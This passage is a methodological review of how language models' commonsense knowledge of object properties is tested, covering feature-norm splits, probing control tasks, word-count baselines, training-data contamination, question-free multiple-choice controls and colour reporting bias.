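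This benchmark is an extended version of the McRae norms, which Maxwell Forbes and colleagues published in 2019. It has 514 concepts and 50 properties, with a label for each of the 25,700 combinations. Gajbhiye and colleagues compared three ways of dividing it:

- **Concept split:** the test concepts are new, but the classifier has seen all 50 properties in training.
- **Property split:** the classifier trains on 40 properties and is tested on the other ten, with the same concepts.
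- **Both held out:** the classifier trains on two thirds of the concepts and two thirds of the properties, and the test combines the remaining concepts with the remaining properties.

Their classifier uses two copies of BERT. One turns the concept into a list of numbers, the other does the same for the property, and the classifier answers "yes" if the two lists match well enough. The score is F1, where precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right and recall is the share of true pairs that get a "yes":

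F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| System | Concept split | Property split | Both held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 26.0 | 26.5 | 26.0 |
| Always "yes" | 30.3 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Nearest neighbour, skip-gram vectors | 70.8 | 25.0 | 17.5 |
| BERT-base | 77.7 | 30.7 | 25.2 |
| BERT-base, extra training on general statements | 79.3 | 50.7 | 46.0 |

About 18% of the pairs are true, so always answering "yes" gives 18% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 30. BERT-base is hardly better than this rule on the property split, and worse when both concepts and properties are new.

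The nearest-neighbour rule shows the problem with the concept split. For a new concept, it finds the most similar training concept and copies its labels. It measures similarity with skip-gram vectors, an older kind of word vector learned by predicting nearby words. The rule scored 70.8 on the concept split, above the 67 that Forbes and colleagues estimated for people on the original task. On the property split, it instead copies the label of the most similar property. This works badly because the closest match for "hot" might be "cold", for example.

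BERT's low scores on the harder splits do not show that it lacked the knowledge. With both held out, it had only about 33 properties from which to learn how to apply its knowledge to the task. Extra training on 100,000 short general statements, such as "Bananas are an important food staple in the tropics", raised its score from 25.2 to 46.0. BERT also did better on the Cambridge norms, which have 3,350 properties, scoring 22.4 with both held out, compared with 8.6 for random guessing. RoBERTa-base scored exactly 0 on the McRae norms with both held out, probably because its training failed.

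### Later results with more training data

Kteich, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling Commonsense Commonalities with Multi-Facet Concept Embeddings*, raised the McRae scores to 86.2 on the concept split, 65.9 on the property split and 67.0 with both held out. They first trained their encoders on about 109,000 concept-property judgements from ChatGPT and 37,000 pairs from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. They also added a third copy of BERT, which selects the part of a concept's vector relevant to a property, such as colour for "yellow". Without the third copy, the scores were 81.7, 62.1 and 59.5.

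Holding out the concepts as well as the properties no longer lowered the best score. Much of the classifier's success therefore probably came from the extra material and not from the McRae labels. But Kteich and colleagues mention no check in their main text for overlap between this material and the test pairs. A property held out of the McRae training set may still have been in the ChatGPT or ConceptNet data. ChatGPT may also have learned from the published norms.

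Newer work holds out whole subject areas. *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings* (Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B and other open models on the taste of foods, such as which of two foods is sweeter. Llama's average accuracy was 53.5% with no special training, close to the 50% expected from guessing. After training on rocks, smells and music, but not taste, it reached 66.2%. Training on 123 general properties with examples from GPT-4o raised it to 72.4%. An earlier study, *Ranking Entities along Conceptual Space Dimensions with LLMs* (Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert, 2024), found that the best transfer to new areas seemed to need at least some perceptual or subjective features in training.

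No published study appears to repeat the McRae splits with a language model from 2025 or 2026.

### Random labels as a control

A trained classifier can also memorise labels. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared real labels with random ones. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal vectors as input, to predict each word's part of speech. The vectors came from ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used the same tag wherever the word occurred, so a probe can only learn these tags by memorising them.

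| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies. The probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the second can learn nearly any labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo's vectors contain grammatical information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

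*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that random tags make the control task unnatural, since a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags falls substantially when the vectors come from a model with random weights. Accuracy on the control therefore depends on the vectors as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

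On a concept split, shuffling the labels within a category would be more informative than using fully random labels, which would be of little use because nothing about apples or pears could help a classifier predict a random label for "peach". If 12 of 20 fruits are "eaten in summer", for instance, the control would assign this property to 12 fruits at random. A classifier that only recognises fruit should do about equally well on real and shuffled labels, while one that knows which fruits people eat in summer should do better on the real ones.

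*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for probes that predict success or failure from a model's internal states. It shuffles the success and failure labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position. All 50 probes had a higher AUROC on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.

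Random labels can also show how little one can conclude from a score on feature norms. In *Prediction is not Explanation*, Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) trained a method to predict all 2,526 McRae features from BERT's word vectors and tested it on held-out concepts. Its ten highest-ranked features, compared with the norms, had an F1 of 0.25. When they gave each noun the same number of random features, the score was still 0.10. When they used the norms themselves as input, which gave the method all the information it needed, it scored only 0.27. One reason for this low score is that 67% of the features each belong to only one noun, so a concept split can never include them in both training and test.

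They also replaced each noun's categories with random ones, so that a raven might be labelled a fruit, a musical instrument and a building. The F1 fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. The drop is small partly because a noun has 13 features on average and only a few name a category. Even so, a total score that barely changes when the categories are random is poor evidence that BERT's vectors contain any particular property.

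### Size comparisons with new objects

Some probes do generalise to unseen objects. Goel, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *How Pre-trained Word Representations Capture Commonsense Physical Comparisons*, trained probes on roughly 100 comparisons, such as whether a house is bigger than a person, and tested them on 486 size comparisons from another dataset. Only about a third of the words in the test comparisons had occurred in training.

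The probes were right on 88% of the comparisons with GloVe vectors, 91% with ELMo and 89% with BERT. An earlier system that used both pictures and text had reached 84%. The answer can sometimes be guessed from one word, since an elephant is bigger than most things, so Goel and colleagues also trained probes on only one of the two words. These scored between 65% and 74%, so the full probes must have used information about both objects. They seem to have learned a single scale of size and placed each object on it.

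GloVe did almost as well as the two language models, although its vectors come from co-occurrence counts. This suggests that word counts contain some real information about the world, at least when a probe can learn from labels how to extract it. But the test holds out only objects, not the property, so a probe could still place a new animal on the scale by its similarity to one in the training data.

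### Why these splits do not test counting

Concept and property splits limit what a classifier can learn from labels, but they do not change the text that a baseline counts. "Juicy peach" has the same frequency whether "peach" is in the training set or the test set. An untrained count baseline therefore gives each noun-property pair the same score under all three of Gajbhiye and colleagues' splits. It may need a cutoff to turn counts into "yes" or "no", but this is only one number that training labels can help to choose. A cloze probe's scores also stay the same across the splits, because the language model gets no training on the task.

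BERT's fall from 77.7 to 25.2 is thus evidence about learning from labels, and does not show whether word counts could pass the benchmark. Suppose a count baseline had an F1 of 40 on the concept split. It would also score about 40 with both concepts and properties held out, beating BERT by about 15 points. This would not mean that counts generalise better, because the harder split only removes labels that BERT learns from and the baseline never used.

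### Grouping pairs by their count

To test a word-count baseline, a researcher can group the correct noun-property pairs by how often the two words occur together in text, including pairs that never do, and compare the systems in each group. The invented example below has 200 correct pairs. A system finds a pair if it ranks the adjective among its first ten answers for the noun.

| Bigram count | Correct pairs | Found by count baseline | Found by language model |
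|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1 (3%) | 12 (30%) |
| 1 to 99 | 80 | 24 (30%) | 36 (45%) |
| 100 or more | 80 | 65 (81%) | 42 (53%) |
| All | 200 | 90 (45%) | 90 (45%) |

The two systems tie overall, but the model finds 12 pairs that have no bigram count, so it cannot be relying on those counts alone. The baseline's results for each count group are less informative. It ranks adjectives by count, so it will nearly always do badly on pairs with low counts and well on pairs with high ones.

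The model's 30% in the first row should be compared with other scores on the same pairs, such as those of the random, adjective-frequency and word-vector baselines. *Similarity-Based Models of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities*, an early study of nouns and verbs, tested methods that estimate the probability of an unseen pair from similar words. Its test data excluded every pair that occurred in the training text, which left 17,152 unseen pairs.

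Another option is to test only adjectives, right and wrong, that have a count of zero. "Loud ambulance" and "orange ambulance" are correct pairs that do not occur in Google's table. Suppose "wooden", "juicy" and "feathered" are wrong for "ambulance" and also have a count of zero. The baseline gives all five adjectives the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. If the model ranks them loud, wooden, orange, juicy, feathered, it places the right adjective above the wrong one in five of the six comparisons, so its AUROC is 0.83.

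The closest published analysis, Kang and Choi's *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2023), concerns encyclopaedic facts such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa". Kang and Choi counted how many documents in the Pile, the training text of the open models GPT-Neo and GPT-J, contain both the subject and the answer. When they chose the answer with the highest count from a closed list for each type of fact, they were right about 60% of the time. This accuracy matched that of GPT-J 6B, the largest model in the comparison.

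Kang and Choi then grouped the facts by the share of the subject's documents that also contain the answer. The models did worse on facts with a lower share, and neither larger models nor training on similar facts removed this pattern. It also held for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although their training text is unpublished and the counts came from the Pile instead. In one case, GPT-J gave London as Tim Mitchell's birthplace. London occurs with the name in 246 documents, while the correct answer, Detroit, occurs with it in 19.

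When GPT-J was wrong, its answer had a higher count than the correct one in 38% of cases overall, but in 95% in the lowest group. This increase is partly automatic, because when the correct answer has a very low count, most wrong answers will have a higher one, even if a system picks them at random. Kang and Choi label the lowest group "0", but its correct answers occur in about 1% of the subject's documents on average.

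*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) uses causal analysis to estimate that about 19% of BERT-base's predictions and 20% of BERT-large's depend on which answer occurs most often with the subject. If the same holds for everyday properties, word counts would explain some, but far from all, of BERT's behaviour.

### What a zero count leaves out

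The main weakness of this split is that the training text can state a fact even when the bigram count is zero. "Loud ambulance" may never occur in the bigram table, while the text includes "the ambulance was very loud" or "a noisy ambulance". Success in the zero group therefore rules out bigram counts as the explanation, but the model may still have learned the fact from other phrasings.

A stricter test counts the documents that contain both words. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) does this for the open model OLMo by searching its training text with a tool called WIMBD. But in a very large collection, nearly every pair of a common noun and a common adjective will appear together in some document, often by accident, so few pairs would have a count of zero. Even counting only bigrams leaves just about 240 correct McRae pairs with a count of zero. Reporting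 results for both definitions would show how much a conclusion depends on the choice.

Earlier versions of a model can provide more unseen pairs. *Black Big Boxes* (2024) examines whether models prefer the usual order of adjectives, as in "big black box". It tests versions saved during training on adjective pairs that the model had not yet encountered. Accuracy on these pairs reached about 85% at its highest, then declined as training continued, probably because the pairs that remained unseen were harder. The same could happen with nouns and properties, so a low score in the zero group may reflect unusual words or doubtful answers in the key and not the missing count itself. (Newly composed phrases are another source of unseen pairs.)

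Raw count may also be the wrong basis for grouping pairs. *Beyond Scaling* (2025) describes facts that a model recalled well although the subject and answer rarely occurred together. The subject was rare, but the answer nearly always appeared with it. The model did badly on other facts whose subject and answer often occurred together but were also common separately. Grouping pairs by the share of the noun's occurrences that include the property, as well as by raw count, would help separate these cases.

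When a model's training text is unpublished, counts from a similar text collection are still more practical than counts estimated from the model itself. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that, for new types of fact, model-based predictions of how often a subject and object occur together were only marginally better than a simple baseline.

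### Answer keys in the training text

Held-out splits also assume that the language model has not already learned from the property norms used to test it. The McRae norms have been public since 2005 and the Cambridge norms since 2013, so the training text of a recent model may include both. If it does, the language model has already seen the properties listed for "peach", even if "peach" is left out of the classifier's training set. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, warn that models with undisclosed training data are extremely difficult to evaluate for this reason. They recommend fully open models where these perform well enough.

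If a model's training text is public, a researcher can search it for a distinctive passage from the answer key, such as several properties of one noun in their published order. A match is strong evidence of a leak, but failing to find one is weaker evidence against a leak, because the text may contain the same norms in another format.

Researchers can ask a closed model for details that general knowledge would not supply. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) does this with 21 models and four widely used psychological questionnaires. It tests whether the models can recall the questions, recall the scoring rules, and choose answers that produce a given score. The models could do all three to a substantial degree.

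A good test of whether a model has seen a set of feature norms would be to ask it how many people listed each property. Anyone who knows about turtles could guess that more people listed "has a shell" than "is green", but not that the first Cambridge tally was 23 to eight. A model that gave the right numbers for many nouns would almost certainly have seen the norms. That wouldn't prove that seeing them raised its benchmark score, since a model might recall a table without using it to complete "Turtles are ___".

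Testing the model on new data gives more direct evidence. The researcher can ask people to list properties for nouns that no published norms cover, then compare the model's scores on the old and new nouns. The count baseline helps show whether the new nouns are simply harder. If the model's score fell from 60% to 45% while the baseline's fell only from 50% to 48%, a leak would be a likely explanation. If both fell by 15 points, the new nouns would probably be harder.

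## Control items with missing nouns, matched wrong answers and new combinations

Control items change the test, whereas splitting an answer key by word count only sorts existing items. A researcher can remove the noun, choose wrong answers that are as common in text as the right ones, or ask about a new combination such as "peeled apple", which lacks some properties of an ordinary apple. The resulting change in score indicates how much a system depended on a particular shortcut.

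### Removing the noun

To measure how much of a system's score depends on the noun, a researcher can replace "Most strawberries are ___" with "Most things are ___", rank the same adjectives, and score the ranking against the key for "strawberry". The new prompt doesn't mention strawberries, so any remaining success comes from a general tendency to rank some adjectives above others. The adjective-frequency baseline is the equivalent control for word counts.

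Yang and colleagues did not run this test, but the repeated answers in their results suggest it would be useful. For example, RoBERTa-large gave the same list for "mittens" and "penguin", and that list includes "black" and "white". It could easily count as a success for "penguin" under A@5, even if the model would give it for many other nouns.

GPT-3 repeated the first five adjectives of its worked example, "kiwi", for 20 nouns. Of these, 17 are fruits (counting rhubarb), and the others are "cap", "cape" and "pine". GPT-3 therefore took some account of the noun, because it mostly repeated the list for things that resemble a kiwi. Replacing "kiwi" with "hammer" in the example would test directly whether it copied the list.

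The noun-free sentence can also help to correct a model's ranking. For each adjective, the researcher subtracts the score without the noun from the score with it:

gain(juicy) = log P(juicy | "Most strawberries are") − log P(juicy | "Most things are")

If the two probabilities for "juicy" are 0.03 and 0.001, the gain is about 3.4. If those for "small" are 0.05 and 0.06, the gain is about −0.2, so "juicy" now ranks above "small". This correction works much like PMI and also favours rare adjectives. If the model's scores are corrected this way, the count baseline should use PMI.

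### Multiple-choice tests without the question

Researchers have studied this kind of control most thoroughly in multiple-choice tests. HellaSwag, a widely used commonsense benchmark from 2019, gives the beginning of a description of an activity and four possible endings. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, removed the beginning from 10,042 items and had ten language models choose from the endings alone. On average, 68% of the answers stayed the same.

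The table gives approximate results for three of the models, in per cent. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Model and method | Right with the question | Right without it | Same answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, most probable ending | 62 | 47 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, most probable ending | 84 | 62 | 71 |
| OLMo 2 32B, most probable ending | 87 | 65 | 74 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, written answer | 92 | 70 | 70 |
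| OLMo 2 32B, written answer | 86 | 50 | 50 |

An unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored the question, because the right ending may be both the most natural sentence by itself and the best continuation. Unchanged wrong answers are stronger evidence that it did, because the question should have steered the model away from them. Llama 3.2 1B gave the same wrong answer both times on 26% of the items. This is also evidence against memorisation as the main cause, since a model that had memorised the benchmark would tend to be right.

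If Llama's answers with and without the question were unrelated, and its errors were spread evenly over the wrong endings, about 36% of the answers would match by chance. The observed match rate of 69% gives a κ of about 0.52.

The results also depend on the scoring method. OLMo 2 kept 74% of its answers when the researchers compared the probabilities of the endings, but only 50% when they included all four endings in the prompt and had it generate its choice. The 68% average is therefore not a fixed share of items for which the question is irrelevant.

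Models can often choose the right ending without seeing the question because many of the wrong endings are poor. An early language model wrote the wrong endings, and Chizhov and colleagues used a newer one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for faults. It found grammatical errors or typos in the wrong endings of 69% of the items, compared with 24% of the right endings. This comparison exaggerates the difference because each item has three wrong endings and only one right one. If each wrong ending had an independent 24% chance of containing an error, 56% of the items would have at least one faulty wrong ending. Implausible content is probably a more useful cue. Gemini found implausible content, such as a recommendation for car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl", in the wrong endings of 85% of the items.

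The models also tended to choose the same endings, right or wrong. Without the question, all ten chose the right ending on 18% of the items, which would almost never happen if they guessed independently. At least one was right on 75% of the items, fewer than the 94% expected from ten independent guessers.

Other benchmarks gave different results. On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical knowledge, Gemma 3 12B got 86.4% of the items right with the question and 77.1% without it. On Winogrande, where the two options are single words, removing the question lowered its accuracy from 58.9% to 49.8%, which is chance. Single words have no grammatical errors or odd phrasing that could reveal the wrong answer. The same is true of the adjectives in a property benchmark, but some adjectives are much more common than others, which could still give the answer away.

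### Cues in the items and counts in text

Questions can contain cues of their own. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, looked for such cues in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, including tests of legal, moral and commonsense reasoning. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended signals.) The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the right answer from the words and word pairs in each item, or from measures such as readability, and tested them on new items.

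These classifiers cannot reason about an item, but their predictions agreed with the answer key at a κ above 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks. The κ was above 0.6 on a test about corporate lobbying and another about spatial relations.

It is less clear whether language models use the same cues. Pacchiardi and colleagues compared the models' accuracy on items the classifiers predicted correctly with their accuracy on the rest. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did better on the predictable items, but the lowest p-value after correction for multiple tests was 0.059. The predictable items may also have been easier for other reasons.

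A cue inside the test items is different from a word count in a text collection. If test writers tend to put "not" in items whose answer is "false", a classifier can learn this pattern from the labelled items, even though "not" doesn't indicate falsehood in ordinary text. A count baseline doesn't use the labels, only regularities in text that existed before anyone wrote the test.

A property benchmark can have both problems. Suppose "small" is correct for 40 nouns in the answer key and "triangular" for only one. A classifier trained on part of the key could learn to prefer "small" for every new noun without using any text. To measure this cue, a researcher can rank the adjectives for each noun by how many *other* nouns have them in the key. A language model that fills in blanks without training on the task can learn the cue this way only if its training text or prompt contains part of the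 key.

The two problems also need different remedies. If each adjective is the right answer as often as it is a wrong one, the adjective alone no longer predicts the answer, but "red strawberry" is still more common in text than "wooden strawberry".

### Wrong answers that are equally common in text

The researcher can remove the advantage of common word pairs by turning the ranking into a choice between two adjectives and choosing a wrong one that occurs about as often as the right one, both with the noun in question and with all nouns. In an invented example, the right answer is "juicy", which occurs 120 times with "strawberry" and 400,000 times with all nouns.

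| Wrong adjective | Count with "strawberry" | Count with all nouns | Raw counts choose | PMI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wooden | 0 | 2,000,000 | juicy | juicy |
| giant | 130 | 4,000,000 | giant | juicy |
| salty | 120 | 400,000 | neither | neither |

Only "salty" is a fair match for "juicy", because it has the same pair count and the same total count. The two adjectives therefore also tie under PMI and every partial correction for frequency.

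Matching the wrong answers on word counts fixes the count baseline's accuracy at 50%, so beating it is not an achievement. Researchers should instead compare the model's score with 50% and with baselines they did not match, such as counts in a wider window and similarity between word vectors. If these baselines also score about 50%, the control has removed most simple associations.

The match may not hold in another text collection. A wrong adjective may have an unusually high count because of a brand name or chance, and its count will often be lower in other text. Word counts from another collection could then favour the right answers again, so the match is worth checking on a second collection.

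People also have to confirm that the wrong answer is wrong. In Google's table, "large ambulance" and "efficient ambulance" are about equally common, so "efficient" matches "large" on frequency. But many people would accept that ambulances are efficient, even though nobody listed that property.

### Changing the noun instead

Another method keeps the property and changes the noun. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, built 49,280 such pairs, for example "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly". A model is right if

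log P(can fly | "A robin") > log P(can fly | "A penguin")

Both sides of the pair contain "can fly", so the general frequency of those words cannot decide the answer. The pairs come from an extended version of the Cambridge norms. In the original norms, people had listed "can breathe" for only six of 152 animals, so without the extension the benchmark could have treated "A dog can breathe" as false.

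Misra and colleagues chose the wrong nouns in four ways. For the property "has striped patterns" and the right noun "zebra", the wrong noun was:

- "horse", the closest in the WordNet classification
- "deer", which shares the most listed properties
- "giraffe", which has the most similar GloVe vector
- "bat", chosen at random

The tests covered 22 models with up to six billion parameters, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. When the wrong noun was chosen at random, even the weakest model was right on 71% of the pairs. When the wrong noun was similar to the right one, accuracy fell by as much as 25 percentage points, and the best result for any model was 76%. Much of the success with random nouns therefore required only broad distinctions, such as telling a bear from a bottle.

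The best model, GPT-J, chose the right noun over all four wrong ones in 53% of cases, far above the 20% expected by chance. A system that gave all five nouns random scores would score the right one highest 20% of the time. Misra and colleagues give chance as 6.25%, the probability of winning four independent coin tosses. That figure is too low because the four comparisons are not independent, since the right noun has the same score in each.

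COMPS does not match the nouns in a pair on how often they appear with the property. "Zebra" and "giraffe" have similar vectors because they occur in similar contexts, but text probably mentions stripes far more often with zebras, so word counts might still pick the right noun. A count baseline would show how many pairs can't be solved with word counts alone, but the main comparison includes only language models.

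### Invented words

Misra and colleagues also put an invented word between the noun and the property: "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly." In the alternative, the wug is a penguin. The sentence "a wug can fly" is unlikely to appear in the models' training text, so they cannot simply recall it.

Average accuracy on these items was 68.9%, slightly higher than the 67.1% for the plain sentences about the same animals. The models could have answered correctly without reasoning from robins to wugs, because "robin" and "fly" still occur close together and an association between the two words is enough to give the right answer. When a model failed on the plain sentence, it still got the version with the invented word right 41.3% of the time.

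A stricter version mentions both animals. The wug is still a robin, and a second invented animal, the dax, is a penguin. The model is right if it scores "a wug can fly" higher than "a dax can fly". Both alternatives contain "robin" and "penguin", so counting which words occur near "fly" no longer helps. Average accuracy fell to 59.2% when the sentence about the penguin came first, and to 47.2%, no better than guessing, when it came second.

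Some larger left-to-right models did much worse than chance when the penguin came second. GPT-J was right only about 24% of the time, counting only items for which it got the plain fact right. It tended to give the property to whichever invented word had been introduced most recently. This is poor evidence that GPT-J lacked the fact that robins fly, because the item also requires keeping track of which invented word goes with which animal. Misra and colleagues did not test people on these items. The models are all several years old, so the result is weak evidence of what current ones can do.

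### A recent example of frequency control

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026), a study of grammar, is a useful example of how to control word frequency and check the result. It rebuilds a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book", in which a model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability. It has 67,000 pairs at each of three levels of word frequency. Words in the middle of the common range occur about 30 times per million words, while the rarest occur less than once in six million.

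Rarer words made the sentences much less probable, but the average accuracy of seven models fell only from 77.5% to 76.0%. White and Arase also searched a large collection of American English for pairs of related words from their sentences, such as a verb and its object. The share of pairs missing from the collection rose from 17.7% for common words to 86.3% for the rarest. The models' grammatical preferences therefore depended little on having seen particular word pairs.

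Accuracy fell most when the answer depended on knowing something about a particular word. For example, "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical and "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because one can readjust something but not flounce it. When White and Arase had the models judge sentences with "yes" or "no", accuracy on one set of passive sentences fell by 15 points. Property questions also depend on knowledge of particular words, so rare nouns would probably lower scores on a property benchmark by more than the average drop in grammar accuracy.

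Part of the models' decline on rare words came from the items. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs, mostly of types on which the models had done worse with rare words. For those types, the speakers could not decide on 15.6% of the pairs with common words and 32.5% of those with the rarest words, often because they did not know a word. When White and Arase kept only the pairs for which at least two of the three speakers chose the intended answer, the models' decline shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2.

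A property benchmark could follow the same steps:

1. Choose right and wrong answers from the same range of word frequency.
2. Match them on how often they occur with the noun.
3. Confirm that several count baselines score about 50%.
4. Have people answer the items, with an option for "cannot decide".
5. Report the models' scores on all the items and on those where people agreed.

### New combinations

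A modifier can change what is true of a noun. An apple is red, but a peeled apple is white. A count baseline that uses only the word "apple" will give the same answer for both. If the choice is always between "red" and "white", it gets only one of them right, so it cannot score above 50% on a test made of such pairs.

In *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 12,315 examples of phrases and properties. They label a property "emergent" if the combination has it but neither part does, as when an apple on a toothpick is unstable. A property is "canceled" if the combination removes it, as when a rotten apple is no longer crisp. It is "component" if it already belongs to one of the parts. Many of the phrases come from comparisons in real text, such as "as unstable as an apple on a toothpick".

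The new phrases are unusual word combinations. Song and colleagues used Google Books to calculate the base-2 PMI between the two main words of each phrase. The average was −1.03, compared with 5.78 for two-word phrases in ConceptNet. The words in the new phrases occur together about half as often as their separate frequencies predict, while those in the ConceptNet phrases occur together about 55 times as often as predicted. The average leaves out phrases that never occurred, so the new phrases as a whole are even rarer.

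However, this PMI is for pairs like "apple" and "toothpick" and does not measure how often the property occurs with either word. A question about a rare phrase can still have an easy answer, such as whether an apple on a toothpick is sweet. To rule out word association, a researcher would also have to count how often the property occurs with the phrase, the noun and the modifier. Song and colleagues compared six language models with people but did not include a count baseline.

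They set two tasks that require a written answer. In one, the system names a new or lost property of a phrase. In the other, it makes up a phrase that gives a noun a new property. GPT-4o then rated how well the property fits the phrase and each of its parts, from 0 to 1. The score for a new property is

max(fit to phrase − best fit to a part, 0)

and the score for a lost property reverses the subtraction. If "unstable" gets 0.8 for an apple on a toothpick, 0.1 for an apple and 0.2 for a toothpick, the score is 0.6, or 60 on the scale in the table.

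| System | Name a new property | Name a lost property | Make up a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.6 | 50.3 | 21.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 40.2 | 52.7 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o | 40.8 | 55.5 | 20.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.6 | 59.8 | 24.2 |
| o1-mini | 42.1 | 61.3 | 24.5 |
| o1 | 43.5 | 68.4 | 32.6 |
| People | 49.2 | 58.6 | 38.0 |
| Answers in the dataset | 58.4 | 69.5 | 59.9 |

People did better than every model at naming new properties and making up phrases, but three models did better than people at naming lost properties. GPT-4o's new properties fitted the phrases nearly as well as people's did (83 for GPT-4o, 85 for people), but they also fitted the separate words better (44 against 38). "Delicious" would be such an answer for an apple on a toothpick. One would expect this pattern from a system that relies on single-word associations, though it could also come from a preference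 for safe answers.

The human scores are only a rough standard. Five students took part, with one to three completing each test sheet, and the researchers kept the best result. GPT-4o also judged its own answers. When two people judged 30 items instead, the students beat GPT-4o on all three tasks, by 8.0, 8.7 and 18.6 points.

Song and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to classify 1,000 properties as new, lost, already present or unrelated. It wrongly treated 29% of the lost properties as still true of the phrase, and 32% of the properties unrelated to the phrase and its parts as true of it. GPT-4o seems to have accepted properties too readily in general, with no sign that familiar associations, such as "red" with "apple", misled it more than unrelated properties did.

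A test of new combinations therefore needs properties that stay the same as well as ones that change. A system that assumed every modifier removes every property would correctly predict that a peeled apple is not red, but wrongly predict that it is not sweet. There appear to be no published results on this benchmark for models from 2025 or 2026.

### The objection to filtering

If researchers remove every item that word counts can answer, the remaining test may no longer represent everyday knowledge. Text often mentions properties because they are true and important, so this filter would remove many ordinary facts along with the shortcuts. The remaining items are also more likely to involve unusual words or mistakes in the answer key.

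The results for HellaSwag support this concern. Chizhov and colleagues warn that removing its faulty items would eliminate most of those based on video descriptions and leave a narrow set of how-to instructions. HellaSwag's creators had already filtered it, keeping wrong endings that fooled the language models of the time but not people. Those models scored below 50% and people about 95%, yet newer models can often pick the right ending without being given the question. Items that researchers select because word counts fail on them could likewise be easy for other systems.

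Filtering the McRae norms would also change the mix of properties in the test. About 49% of the correct pairs concern general properties, which nearly all members of a class have. The bigram baseline found 36.5% of these pairs and 58.8% of the others. Removing the pairs it found would leave roughly 500 with general properties and 330 with other properties, raising the general share to about 60%. The filtered test might work as a benchmark of what things are usually like, but its scores would not be comparable with the original ones.

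It is safer to keep the full test and mark the controlled items within it. The score on all the items estimates how well a system does on the properties people list, and the score on the controlled items shows whether it still does well when word counts don't help. If a model scored 80% on the full test but only 55% on two-choice items with matched wrong answers, the 80% would be weak evidence of knowledge beyond word association.

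## Colour tests where text and fact disagree

Most people think of bananas as yellow, but "green banana" occurs about 4.3 times as often as "yellow banana" in Google Books, according to Paik and colleagues. A system that follows these counts will answer "green", while one that has learned the typical colour will answer "yellow". If counts and fact agree, as they probably do for lemons, both systems give the same answer, so a researcher can't tell them apart.

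The most informative items are therefore those where word counts give the wrong colour. Suppose a test has 100 objects and word counts give the right colour for 60 of them. The invented figures below show how many objects two systems get right.

| System | 60 objects where counts are right | 40 objects where counts are wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the counts | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Knows 60% of the colours, whatever the counts | 36 | 24 | 60 |

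The two systems tie overall, and only the 40 objects in the third column show that the second one captures information missing from the counts. Wrong answers for these objects also help separate errors that may come from following the text, such as "green" for bananas, from other mistakes, such as "purple". When Liu and colleagues gave RoBERTa-large the sentence "It is commonly known that most bananas have the color ___", its first answer was "green".

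Word counts can mislead for several reasons. One is reporting bias, since writers may mention that a banana is green because this is worth knowing. Another is names. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) reports that the most common colour for "penguin" in Wikipedia is blue, because "blue penguin" is the name of a species. When items are chosen because counts disagree with the answer key, some of the disagreements will also come from mistakes in the key.

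### How people, counts and small models rated colours

For CoDa, Paik and colleagues took common objects from an image collection and left out general words such as "food" and transparent things such as windows. Crowd workers rated how often each object appears in each of eleven colours, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers converted each object's ratings into percentages that add up to 100, so carrots, for example, are 80% orange and 2% brown. Every batch of objects included spinach, and the researchers rejected a worker's batch unless its ratings made spinach more than half green.

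They then sorted the 521 objects into three groups:

- 198 single-colour objects, such as lemons, which are 73% yellow
- 208 objects with two to four typical colours, such as wine
- 115 objects that can have any colour, such as cars

As reporting bias predicts, a colour word precedes the names of single-colour objects in 5.6% of their occurrences in Google Books, compared with 9.7% for objects with several colours and 20.3% for objects that can be any colour.

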